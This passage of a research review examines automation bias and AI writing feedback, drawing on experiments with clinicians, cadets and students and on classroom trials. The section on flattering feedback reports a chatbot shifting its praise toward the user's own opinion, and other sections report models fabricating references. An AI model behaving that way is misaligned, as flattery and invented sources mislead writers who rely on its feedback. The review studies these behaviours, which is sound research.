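| All four | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Across the four studies, clinicians were much more likely to keep a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. The overall figures mostly reflect the endoscopy study, which had 274 of the participants, but the MRI study had the most extreme result. Its clinicians were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice, and they hardly ever changed their answers after seeing it, so they avoided almost all of the AI's mistakes but didn't benefit from most of its correct advice.

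This seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues' finding, but the procedures were different. Campagner and colleagues asked for a diagnosis before showing the advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues warned that people may stick to an answer they have already given. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists saw the suggestion while they made their ratings. Software that rewrites a sentence before its author has reread it is closer to Dratsch's procedure, while feedback on a finished draft is closer to Campagner's.

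The effect of experience also varied between studies. Novices reading heart traces responded to a plain verdict from the AI more appropriately than chance would predict, and experts less so. In the endoscopy study, the AI helped both trainees and specialists, and the researchers thought both groups should resist it less. The X-ray study included only seven orthopaedic doctors, so differences between its residents and specialists mean little.

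### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) grouped people by military training instead of years of experience. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were about the cadets' age and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time by design.

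In the easier rounds, the public switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

They also report that the public rejected right advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. These figures are probably misleading. Only about half of the trials contained right advice, so rejecting it in 45% of all trials would mean ignoring it nine times out of ten. The number of trials suggests that the count includes people who had already chosen the right answer before the algorithm agreed with them. They had nothing to change, so keeping their answer was not a sign of aversion to the algorithm.

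The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to a computer's. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also knew more about AI, partly because they took the survey in 2025 and the public took it in 2022. Military training may have helped, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

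One result shows how hard it is to define good judgement about a tool. Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Considering how well a tool has been tested is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

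### Skill, confidence and knowledge of AI

Besides being more skilled, experts are often more confident than novices, and they may know more or less about the software advising them. Most of the medical experiments grouped people only by experience, so they cannot show which of these differences protected the experts.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to separately measure people's familiarity with AI, their use of it, and their knowledge of how it works. They asked 9,000 adults about each and gave them the aircraft task. The younger adults in this sample later served as the comparison group for the cadets.

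People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after seeing its advice, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people become overconfident about AI when they know a little about it, and learn its limits as they know more. If the same is true of writers, a student who has just started using a chatbot may trust it more than one who has barely heard of it.

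The curve has two weaknesses as evidence of automation bias. It counts every switch, including switches to right answers, so a lower rate could mean better judgement or less use of good advice. It also includes very few people at the top of the range, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In a further analysis of people who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people with little skill at a task choose which advice to follow. Jing, who investigated Pigai's database before keeping "dim sum", is a similar case, though she also knew the term.

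Horowitz and Kahn treat practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, because participants found out how well they had done, but the scores also measure skill. People who got every practice aircraft right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

Goddard's family doctors rated their confidence on a six-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.76 for answers they later changed and 4.5 for answers they kept. Confidence had no significant relationship with years of practice, so it was not just a proxy for experience. Doctors with high trust in the software and low confidence in themselves changed the most answers, as Lee and Moray's theory predicts. But when Goddard tested trust and confidence together, only trust had a statistically significant effect. Ranalli's small study of Grammarly users also suggested that trust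 mattered.

Low confidence can be useful if the advice is good. In Campagner's MRI study, when clinicians with below-average confidence changed their answers after seeing a plain AI verdict, every change was for the better. Among more confident clinicians, only about half of the changes were. But when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced it, the less confident clinicians seem to have done worse. This matters for writers because chatbots usually explain their suggestions.

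In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 office workers gave 936 examples of how they had used generative AI in their jobs. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. This agrees with the idea that deference depends on both kinds of confidence. However, the survey relied on people's own reports of their thinking and did not test whether they had caught the AI's mistakes.

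These studies support only part of the prediction that trust minus self-confidence determines deference. Trust and self-confidence both seem to matter, but none of the experiments raised people's confidence while leaving their skill unchanged. Skill and confidence usually rise together, so it is also unclear whether skill still affects deference once researchers account for confidence.

### Trials with language models

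Most of the advice in these experiments was a label, a mark on a picture or a short recommendation. Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make it more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* says a stronger bias is plausible, but found no direct test of it in the studies it reviewed.

Wrong advice from language models can mislead even trained professionals. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice biased physicians' diagnoses.

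In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a larger trial on work closer to writing, in which they gave management consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had started below average improved their scores by 43%, and those who had started above average by 17%. The researchers also set a business problem on which they expected the model to mislead people. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without.

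The same tool can therefore help weaker workers catch up on one task and make people worse at another. The consultants could not easily tell from the quality of the prose which kind of task they had. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the same problem might not mislead anyone now, but users still have to recognise the tasks that newer models get wrong.

### How closely writing resembles these tasks

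Correcting grammar is the part of writing most like these experiments. In "A dog stole bone from butcher", the missing articles are errors, and a suggestion either fixes them or does not. A learner unsure about articles is in a similar position to a new radiologist unsure about a scan.

Questions of style or argument may have several good answers, so a writer who rejects a sound rewording may keep a sentence that was just as good, whereas a radiologist who rejects the right rating has made a mistake. Refusing advice may therefore hurt expert writers less than it hurt the clinicians in Campagner's studies. Writing advice is also harder to score, since two skilled editors could disagree about whether a suggestion was flawed.

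Writers can inspect an AI suggestion in a way that radiologists often cannot, because a rating on a scale contains no evidence that it is right. A writer can compare a rewritten sentence with the original, look up a phrase, ask the chatbot for its reason, or accept half of the change. These options should make flawed suggestions easier to catch, but mainly for people who know enough to use them. For example, a beginner who cannot see the difference between two prepositions learns little from reading both versions.

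The clinicians and cadets also had no private information comparable to a writer's knowledge of their own intent. Novices saw the same evidence as experts but understood it less well.

The experiments used unusually unreliable advice, which was wrong in 30% of cases for the family doctors, 24% for the radiologists and about half for the cadets. A current chatbot correcting articles is wrong much less often, which makes accepting every correction a better policy. But after a long run of good corrections, a writer may also be less likely to notice a bad one. In the aviation research that Goddard reviewed, people monitored highly reliable automation less carefully than automation that failed more often.

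Medical novices are also a poor proxy for beginners in a language. Even the least experienced of Dratsch's radiologists were doctors with years of training, while a writer at A2 level may not understand all the words in a suggestion. If resistance to wrong advice depends on knowledge, A2 writers could be more vulnerable than any group in these experiments. But experience is a rough guide to skill, as the family doctors showed, and language tests measure proficiency more directly than years of practice measure the ability to read a scan.

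## Experiments with flawed AI writing suggestions

Medical researchers could count how often doctors followed wrong advice because they had planted it themselves. Tao and colleagues did the same for writing. Students on a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions on each proposal. On the researchers' instructions, it made one sound and one flawed suggestion about each of four subjects:

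| Subject | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A relevant theory that supports the hypothesis | A made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | Useful details about collecting the data | An irrelevant source of data |
| Analysis | A workable improvement to the analysis | A conclusion that would not follow from the results |
| Writing | A fix for a real problem of clarity, organisation or grammar | A structure that puts the hypothesis after a long background section |

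One of the researchers checked 152 of these suggestions, and 147 were as intended.

### Choosing with and without giving a reason

The researchers assigned the students to groups at random. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Everyone saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
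|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
| Right decisions out of eight | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time taken by those students | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time taken by the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who didn't have to give reasons made the right decision only slightly more often than chance. Those who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions. Their acceptance rate for sound suggestions was five points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

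Another 62 students first chose whether to accept all, none or some of the suggestions, much as users of commercial chatbots do. In this group, 32% accepted all of them, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. So requiring extra clicks did not by itself make students more selective.

Requiring students to give reasons may have reduced the share who accepted every suggestion, although the drop from 31% to 16% could be due to chance. It also seems to have helped the other students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones. The averages imply that these students accepted 83% of sound suggestions and 30% of flawed ones when they gave reasons, compared with 73% and 49% when they didn't.

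Students who accepted every suggestion spent less than seven seconds on each one if they gave no reasons and about 15 seconds if they did, though much of that time was presumably spent typing.

The experiment can't show that writing a reason caused the improvement, because doing so also took longer, and being asked for a reason may have hinted that some of the suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues reply that suspicious students would have rejected more of the good suggestions too. That rules out blanket suspicion, but a hint could also have made students read more carefully, which would help them tell good suggestions from bad without any writing.

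### What the reasons revealed

When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague reason, such as "it's reasonable". Others relied on a rule of thumb, like the student who accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence always nice". Several accepted the unsuitable structure because it would improve the flow, repeating the claim made in the suggestion.

Some students also rejected flawed suggestions without noticing the flaw. Twenty-four rejected the made-up theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. A student who reasons this way would also reject a real theory that contradicted their argument, although good academic writing deals with opposing evidence. Only 14 of the 64 students questioned whether the theory or its references were true. Some tried to look up the source, some knew enough about learning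 to see that the claim was wrong, and some wanted to check before accepting it.

By contrast, 22 students identified the faulty logic in the suggestion about results. They could do that by reading carefully, whereas a made-up reference looks much like a real one until someone searches for it.

The gain in discrimination therefore overstates how much better students understood the suggestions. Tao and colleagues also didn't score the revised drafts, so we don't know how much the better decisions improved the writing.

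### Whether students who knew less benefited

Tao and colleagues did not measure how much the students already knew about learning theory or data analysis, and the activity was anonymous. The students came from many subjects and included both undergraduates and master's students, so their knowledge probably varied widely. The experiment therefore can't be used to test the prediction that novices accept more wrong advice than experts. It also didn't examine L2 writers in particular.

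It also cannot show which students benefit from giving reasons. Those who knew little may have gained the most, if they would otherwise have accepted everything, or they may have gained nothing, because a student who has never studied learning theory has no grounds for doubting a made-up one. Tao and colleagues worry about the second possibility and warn that such checks could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

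This warning is worth taking seriously because some students changed "according to" after Write & Improve flagged it, even though they doubted the flag. Asking them for a reason would have made them put their doubt into words, but they still wouldn't have known whether the phrase was correct.

Researchers could help settle the question by giving students a short knowledge test before the task. They could then see whether requiring students to give reasons improved the lowest scorers' ability to tell good suggestions from flawed ones as much as it improved the highest scorers'.

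### How often AI feedback is wrong

Half of the suggestions in this experiment were flawed, which Tao and colleagues say is well above the rate for current models. Their rate depends heavily on what the feedback is about.

AI feedback on grammar is usually right. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, studied 1,899 students on a university English course, most at B1 level, who could get feedback on their essays from systems built on GPT-4o. Four experienced teachers rated a sample of the comments. For the two systems in which GPT-4o wrote the comments itself, the teachers judged 94% and 98% of the corrections valid, and 92% and 96% of the comments factually correct.

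Students could also like or dislike each comment, and 92% of their ratings were likes. The teachers did not rate the liked comments significantly higher than the disliked ones. The students may have been unable to tell good comments from bad, but there were only 45 dislikes in the study, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

In *Comparing AI and human feedback at higher education*, Cengiz and Yigitoglu Aptoula (2025) examined 1,986 GPT-4o comments on 117 texts by Turkish students at levels A1 to B1. They judged 5.54% of the comments correct but unnecessary or too advanced, and 6.35% wrong. That error rate is low, but each text had about 17 comments, so a student would see about one wrong comment per text on average.

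It is harder to say which word choices are wrong. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) compared professional and AI proofreading of 656 essays by learners in Asia. On average, GPT-4o's versions contained about 20 more distinct words than the originals, while the professionals' versions contained fewer than one more. GPT-4o also chose rarer and more abstract words. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, because the professionals were told not to rewrite the essays and GPT-4o was not. Replacing a plain word with a rarer one isn't necessarily a mistake, but it can change the meaning, and a learner who doesn't know the new word can't tell whether it has.

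AI feedback on argument is more often incomplete than false. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports that university instructors pointed out a conceptual error in 15.0% of their comments, compared with 4.8% to 7.4% for language models. The models mostly listed missing content and suggested general improvements. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), Tan, Nam and colleagues compared school teachers' comments on essays with those from six models, including GPT-5.2. The teachers asked for a mechanical fix in 48% of their comments, and the models did so in 73% of theirs.

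In an example from *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026), a student had written a paragraph about the shows and music they enjoyed with their twin. The teacher asked how the details worked together to develop one central idea, and who the essay was for. Gemini 2 Flash pointed out that several sentences in a row began with "I love". This was true, but fixing it would still leave the paragraph without a point. The teachers also changed their focus depending on how well a student was doing, and none of the six models, all of them older, matched them.

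Planted errors can't measure this weakness, because a writer has no chance to reject a comment that the AI never made.

References are the least reliable part of AI writing suggestions. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of references that researchers could not confirm as real ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Experts do not always catch made-up references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences, in which the share with made-up references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The researchers who wrote those papers knew their field and could have checked each reference in a minute, but some evidently didn't.

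None of these figures covers the newest models, which probably make fewer mistakes. The best available evidence on recent models comes from *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine of them on 1,000 language-teaching tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, earning 85.5% of the available marks, but all the models were worse at giving feedback and evaluating performance than at planning lessons. The marks measure how well answers met expert criteria, so a score of 85.5% doesn't mean that 14.5% of the advice was wrong.

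Human feedback contains mistakes too. Sung and colleagues cite a study in which 14 proofreaders each made between 113 and 472 changes to the same essay, and some of the changes introduced new errors.

### The same students with fewer flawed suggestions

Suppose that only five out of 100 suggestions are flawed, which is close to the figures for grammar, and that students accept sound and flawed suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment.

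| | Right decisions if 50 of 100 are flawed | Right decisions if 5 of 100 are flawed | Flawed suggestions accepted, out of 5 | Sound suggestions rejected, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 50 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Choosing without reasons | 58 | 79 | 3.3 | 18 |
| Choosing with reasons | 73 | 85 | 2.1 | 13 |

In the experiment, accepting every suggestion was the worst policy. If 5% of suggestions were flawed, it would be the best, at least if every mistake mattered equally. Students who gave reasons would avoid about three flawed suggestions but lose 13 sound ones, so their choices would be better than accepting everything only if a flawed suggestion did at least 4.5 times as much harm as a sound one did good. For students who didn't give reasons, the harm would have to be about ten times the good.

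Asking for reasons would also take a lot of time. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons spent about 22 seconds longer on each suggestion. Over 100 suggestions, they would spend about 37 more minutes and accept only 1.2 fewer flawed ones. That time may be worth spending to avoid a made-up reference, but hardly to avoid a misplaced comma. References are also wrong much more than 5% of the time. So teachers who want students to justify their decisions would do better to ask about sources and arguments than about every correction.

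Students' acceptance rates would probably change too, because rare errors may be harder to catch. If 5% of suggestions were flawed, about two thirds of lists of eight would contain no flaws. A student who checks several lists and finds nothing wrong has good reason to check less carefully, as people did in the aviation research.

The experiment's design may also have made the flaws easier to spot. Each flawed suggestion appeared in the same list as a sound one on the same subject, so students could compare a real theory with a made-up one. A student who caught one bad suggestion could become suspicious of the rest. GPT-4.1 had also produced the flaws on request, and a model's unintended mistakes may be less obvious.

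Students who mostly saw good advice might reject fewer sound suggestions. They might also learn which kinds of feedback to distrust, since AI makes mistakes much more often in references than in corrections to articles.

### Other ways to make writers check

Tao and colleagues built on a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which tested "cognitive forcing functions". These make people think before taking advice from AI, for example by delaying the advice or requiring them to press a button to see it. People followed wrong advice less often with these obstacles, but disliked the designs that worked best. The benefits were also greater on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Enjoying such thinking is a matter of motivation rather than skill, but the result is another sign that these checks may not help everyone equally.

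Some teachers already ask students to explain their decisions about AI output in writing. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require a log with 50 to 75 words on each decision. They also describe a study by Omar Alshehri and colleagues in which Saudi learners of English kept similar logs as part of a longer course on using AI. The learners wrote more fluently afterwards and said they thought more critically, but other parts of the course may have been the cause.

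Another approach is to make people think before the AI writes anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 office workers each write two short professional documents with AI. For the first document, half used an interface that asked about their goals and helped them break the task into parts before it produced a draft. These workers wrote better documents than the others, both then and on the second task, when everyone used an ordinary interface. They also found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding.

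This approach could suit weaker writers, because even a beginner can say who an email is for and what it should achieve. However, the experiment didn't include planted mistakes, so it doesn't show whether planning helps people reject bad suggestions. The workers also had AI for both documents, so they may just have learned to write better prompts.

A third idea is to show people how much they are borrowing. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write about a short story with and without AI suggestions. People who had seen a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording, structure and tone. Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that rise as a draft becomes more similar to the AI's text, and watched four students use it. One tried to keep the bars low, while another looked at them and decided there was room to rely on the AI more.

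Four students are too few to show whether the editor works. The editor also measures similarity, not quality, so a draft that adopts an excellent correction gets a higher reading than one that ignores it. A weak writer who swaps in synonyms to lower the reading could easily make the text worse.

Links to sources give people knowledge, whereas delays, written reasons and similarity bars only encourage them to use their own judgement. Welzel and Vincent describe research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more, while links to sources helped them rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. For a learner unsure about "according to", a link to a dictionary entry or a page of real examples would probably be more useful than a box asking for a reason. Researchers have yet to compare links with requests for reasons among writers of different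 skill.

### When AI feedback flatters the writer

A chatbot can also mislead a writer by praising a weak draft. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One set prioritised accuracy over agreement, two called for mild or strong flattery, and one left the model's behaviour unchanged. Naveed and Fain tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a user argued for a wrong one. Then 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about an order of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback from one version.

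| Version | Correct answers after a user argued back | Average gain in email score, out of 5 | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 0.34 | 15 |
| Unchanged | 60% | 0.29 | 9 |
| Mild flattery | 45% | 0.32 | 7 |
| Strong flattery | 9% | 0.24 | 9 |

People who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added significantly more words than those who got it from the mildly flattering version, but the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly.

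This is weaker evidence that flattery is harmless than it seems. The emails were easy, so there may have been little to criticise. The result is also imprecise, as the accuracy-first version could have raised the final score by up to 0.18 points more than the unchanged one, more than half the average gain. An AI grader assigned the scores, and Naveed and Fain did not report separate results for weaker writers.

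Tests of the model give a better reason for concern, because its feedback moved towards what the user already thought. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the unchanged version gave more positive feedback in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. When users said they really disliked it, the figure was only 2%. Both figures would be about 50% if the user's opinion had no influence. Such feedback is least useful to writers who misjudge their own work, because an overconfident beginner will hear that the draft is good and an anxious but capable writer will hear that it is bad.

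In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version about 0.5 points lower than the unchanged one for trust and about 0.8 points lower for respect. If people respond to writing feedback the same way, and defer to tools they trust, they may be less willing to follow the most reliable tool. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which flattering AI made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

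### Whether labels change what writers accept

The most direct way to test for deference is to change the stated source of a suggestion and keep the suggestion the same. Researchers have done this mainly to study what people think of feedback. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which teachers read AI-written feedback with randomly assigned labels. They rated it as less credible, useful and fair when it was labelled as AI-written, and 73% preferred the version labelled as a teacher's.

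A lower rating doesn't necessarily make people less likely to use the feedback. In their own experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues gave 273 trainee teachers a badly written learning goal for a mathematics lesson, along with feedback from an expert, another student or ChatGPT. The trainees had to guess who had written the feedback. They recognised ChatGPT's only 36% of the time, barely better than chance, and rated it higher when they thought a person had written it.

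When participants revised the goal, however, the number of suggestions they used did not depend significantly on the feedback's real source or on whether they had guessed that source correctly. They used more suggestions from feedback that the researchers had rated as better, so they seem to have been responding to the content.

But the trainees had instructions to carry out the feedback's suggestions and not to use their own ideas, so the source of the feedback could make little difference. The analysis of revisions also included only 160 people, and the researchers did not assign beliefs about the source at random.

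Writers can also respond differently to AI and human feedback when neither is labelled. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites a study in which students who didn't know the source rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing, but less than 20% of instructors' comments. Prejudice against AI can't explain this difference, so the students probably found the AI comments less useful.

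L2 writers may react to labels differently from trainee teachers. Jacobsen and colleagues mention a study by Kao and Reynolds in which students who believed their feedback came from automated writing software did better on L2 writing tasks than those who believed it came from a teacher. To find out whether such beliefs lead to deference, researchers would need to give writers at several levels of proficiency the same sound and flawed suggestions, randomly labelled as coming from AI or from a teacher. If weaker writers accepted more flawed suggestions under one label, the label would be influencing them.

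## Classroom trials of AI feedback on writing

Classroom trials follow students for longer than the experiments with flawed suggestions did, and some test what students can do afterwards. They come closer to answering Hyland's question of whether AI feedback improves writers or only their drafts.

He argues that the answer depends on how students use the feedback. Correcting surface errors improves the current draft, but in his view students learn only if they think about the corrections and understand them, rather than accepting them passively.

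Hyland also doubts that chatbots can give useful advice about argument. He and Kevin Jiang compared 145 student essays with ChatGPT's essays on the same topics, and found that ChatGPT's had fewer hedges, fewer questions to readers and fewer uses of "I". He concludes that ChatGPT lacks "the resources to offer useful feedback". But the comparison shows only how ChatGPT writes in response to one short prompt. A chatbot may still be able to point out that a paragraph needs a question, even if its own essays contain few. A better test is to give students the feedback and see whether they improve.

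### Trials of older software

In 2019, Stevenson and Phakiti concluded that second-language students who used automated writing evaluation made fewer errors in later drafts of the same essay, but did not transfer what they learned to other writing tasks. Truscott and Hsu had found the same pattern when a teacher underlined students' errors.

Later reviews are more positive, but some leave Hyland's question open. ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback*, an article from an American association for educators, describes a meta-analysis of AWE trials with about 2,800 students. The average effect was medium-sized, and larger for multilingual learners. However, the meta-analysis combined results from students' revisions with results from new tasks, as Russell and Spada had done for teachers' corrections, so its average is weak evidence of learning.

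In *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026) combined 33 studies from 2011 to 2024, covering both older software and chatbots, and found an average effect of 0.36. They separated tests at the end of a course from later tests.

| Aspect of writing | Effect at the end of the course | Effect on later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, such as grammar and spelling | 0.31 | 0.02 |
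| Deeper, such as structure and content | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The gains in grammar and spelling disappeared, as Hyland would expect. The second row shows larger gains in structure and content on later tests. This is more likely because the few studies with later tests differed from the rest than because students kept improving after the feedback stopped. Scherer and colleagues also found that little of the learning transferred to new writing tasks.

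L2 learners seemed to benefit most, with an effect of 0.46 on deeper aspects of writing and 0.77 on surface ones, though the surface effect was only borderline significant. Grammarly and Pigai had statistically significant effects and ChatGPT did not. The differences between the tools were not significant, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT was worse.

Software may work differently when a teacher also gives feedback. Luo, Xia and Lu (2025), in *A Systematic Review of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a university English course in which Han and Sari gave some students feedback from both a teacher and the software Criterion, and others feedback from a teacher alone. Students who received both improved more in grammar and mechanics but not in content, which is roughly what one would expect from adding a grammar checker.

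### AI feedback compared with a teacher's

Trials of chatbots often compare them with teachers or tutors. In 2023, Escalante and colleagues followed students through a six-week course and found no difference in learning between those who received AI feedback and those who received a tutor's. Students who had experienced both were split about evenly over which they preferred. Those who preferred the tutor liked being able to ask follow-up questions in person, while the others found the AI feedback clearer and more consistent.

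*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. The average difference in performance was 0.25 in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.60. AI feedback is therefore unlikely to have been much worse than human feedback on average, and it could have been moderately better. A separate analysis of language and writing studies gave similar results. But these studies varied so much that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one class.

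When students improve as much with AI feedback as with a teacher's, both groups might have improved simply by writing every week. To show whether either kind of feedback taught them anything, these trials need a group that gets no feedback, as Ferris wanted in experiments on teachers' corrections.

Better feedback also doesn't guarantee more revision. In *Generative AI offers more but students revise less*, raters scored a step-by-step reasoning model's feedback on argumentative essays above a teacher's comments, but students revised less in response to it. Comparisons of feedback quality are much easier to run than trials, but they can be misleading about how feedback affects students.

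### When teaching assistants edit the AI's comments

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports a trial in which students never saw raw AI output. The 354 students were taking an introductory economics course at an American university, so this was not a study of second-language writers. They wrote two assignments, including one on policies affecting the almond milk market, and revised each after receiving comments from one of 11 teaching assistants.

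A system called FeedbackWriter checked each draft against the marking scheme and suggested comments, which the assistants could use, edit or ignore. For the first assignment, the researchers randomly chose which assistants and their classes would work with these suggestions and which would work without them, then swapped the two groups for the second. The assistants overruled about 11% of the AI's judgements on whether a draft met a criterion.

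Drafts improved from 47% to 69% with the AI-assisted comments and from 50% to 67% with ordinary ones. After adjusting for students' first drafts and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI assistance improved the revised drafts by five percentage points, an effect size of 0.50.

Two features of the trial may have made this effect larger. Assistants who saw the AI's suggestions wrote many more comments, about 15 per draft on the second assignment compared with 7.5 without AI, so students may have benefited from the number of comments rather than their quality. GPT-4o also scored the drafts by much the same method that FeedbackWriter used to choose its comments, so students may have scored higher for fixing the problems the system tends to flag, although GPT-4o's judgements matched a human expert's about 85% of the time.

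The day after the revised draft was due, students could take a quiz on the economics they had written about. Students with AI-assisted feedback averaged 59% and the others 56%. But the second quiz was much harder than the first and accounted for more of the scores in the group without AI, which alone would produce a difference of about three points. After adjustment, the students with AI-assisted feedback scored 0.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

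The adjustment is flawed because it compared students whose revised drafts were equally good. If better feedback led to a better revision, and making that revision taught the student some economics, the adjustment would remove that benefit. It can't have removed much, however, because a revised draft that was five points better went with a quiz score only about half a point higher.

The assistants' extra comments clearly improved the drafts but had little or no effect on what students knew a day later. The researchers suggest that one revision gave students too little practice with each idea. The quiz did not test writing, so students could have learned about constructing an argument without it showing in their scores.

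### New writing without feedback

The best evidence on second-language writers comes from a German trial led by Jennifer Meyer and described in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*. In the trial, 459 upper secondary pupils wrote an argumentative essay in English as a foreign language, then revised it with either feedback from GPT-3.5 or no feedback. The AI feedback improved the revisions slightly, with an effect size of 0.19.

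According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, Meyer told the model to skip praise and go straight to criticism. In earlier research, students who received general praise first thought their work was good enough and put less effort into revising. Teachers who saw the AI's feedback asked why it was so negative.

The pupils then wrote a second essay on a new topic. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a difference of 0.13 in favour of those who had received AI feedback, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.259). The *p*-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.36, so the pupils may have learned nothing, or the feedback may have improved their new essays more than their revisions. The Hechinger Report's summary, that they failed to write any better, is more definite than this result supports. Even a successful method might show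 little after a single round of feedback.

*Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial, though not one focused on L2 writers. Over ten weeks, 1,176 first-year science students at four universities wrote three short scientific arguments and revised each one. Their 48 classes were randomly assigned to four kinds of feedback. One group received comments from two classmates, and a second received comments from GPT-5, which could not rewrite their text. A third group assessed their own drafts against the marking criteria before seeing GPT-5's comments. The fourth assessed their own drafts, received comments from classmates and GPT-5, and explained which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected.

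In the final week, all the students wrote a new argument under supervision, without AI or the internet. Both scores in the table use a scale from 4 to 16.

| Feedback during the course | Average gain from first draft to revision | Score on the new argument |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, classmates, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

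Students who received only AI feedback improved their drafts more than those who received only classmates' comments (an effect of 0.25), but scored slightly lower on the new argument (−0.12, not statistically significant). The revised drafts alone would have made AI feedback look like the better teaching method.

Students who assessed their own drafts before seeing the AI's comments did better than the AI-only group on both measures, with an effect of 0.39 on the new argument. This supports Hyland's view that students need to engage actively with AI feedback to learn from it. In interviews, these students said they used the AI's comments for comparison rather than as an answer key.

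But self-assessment also took extra time and gave students practice with the criteria used to mark the final test, so they might have learned as much from it without the AI. The result for the AI-only group doesn't mean that AI feedback taught them nothing, since the students they were compared with may have learned a good deal from reviewing each other's work.

The gap between revision and learning found with teachers' corrections therefore also appears with AI feedback, most clearly in the economics and science courses. The evidence is weaker for L2 writers using chatbots. Meyer's trial found no significant gain in new writing, but its estimate is too imprecise to show that students gained less there than in their revisions. The gap may also depend on how teachers organise the feedback, because in Ates's trial the students who assessed themselves first did better on both the revisions and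 the new argument.

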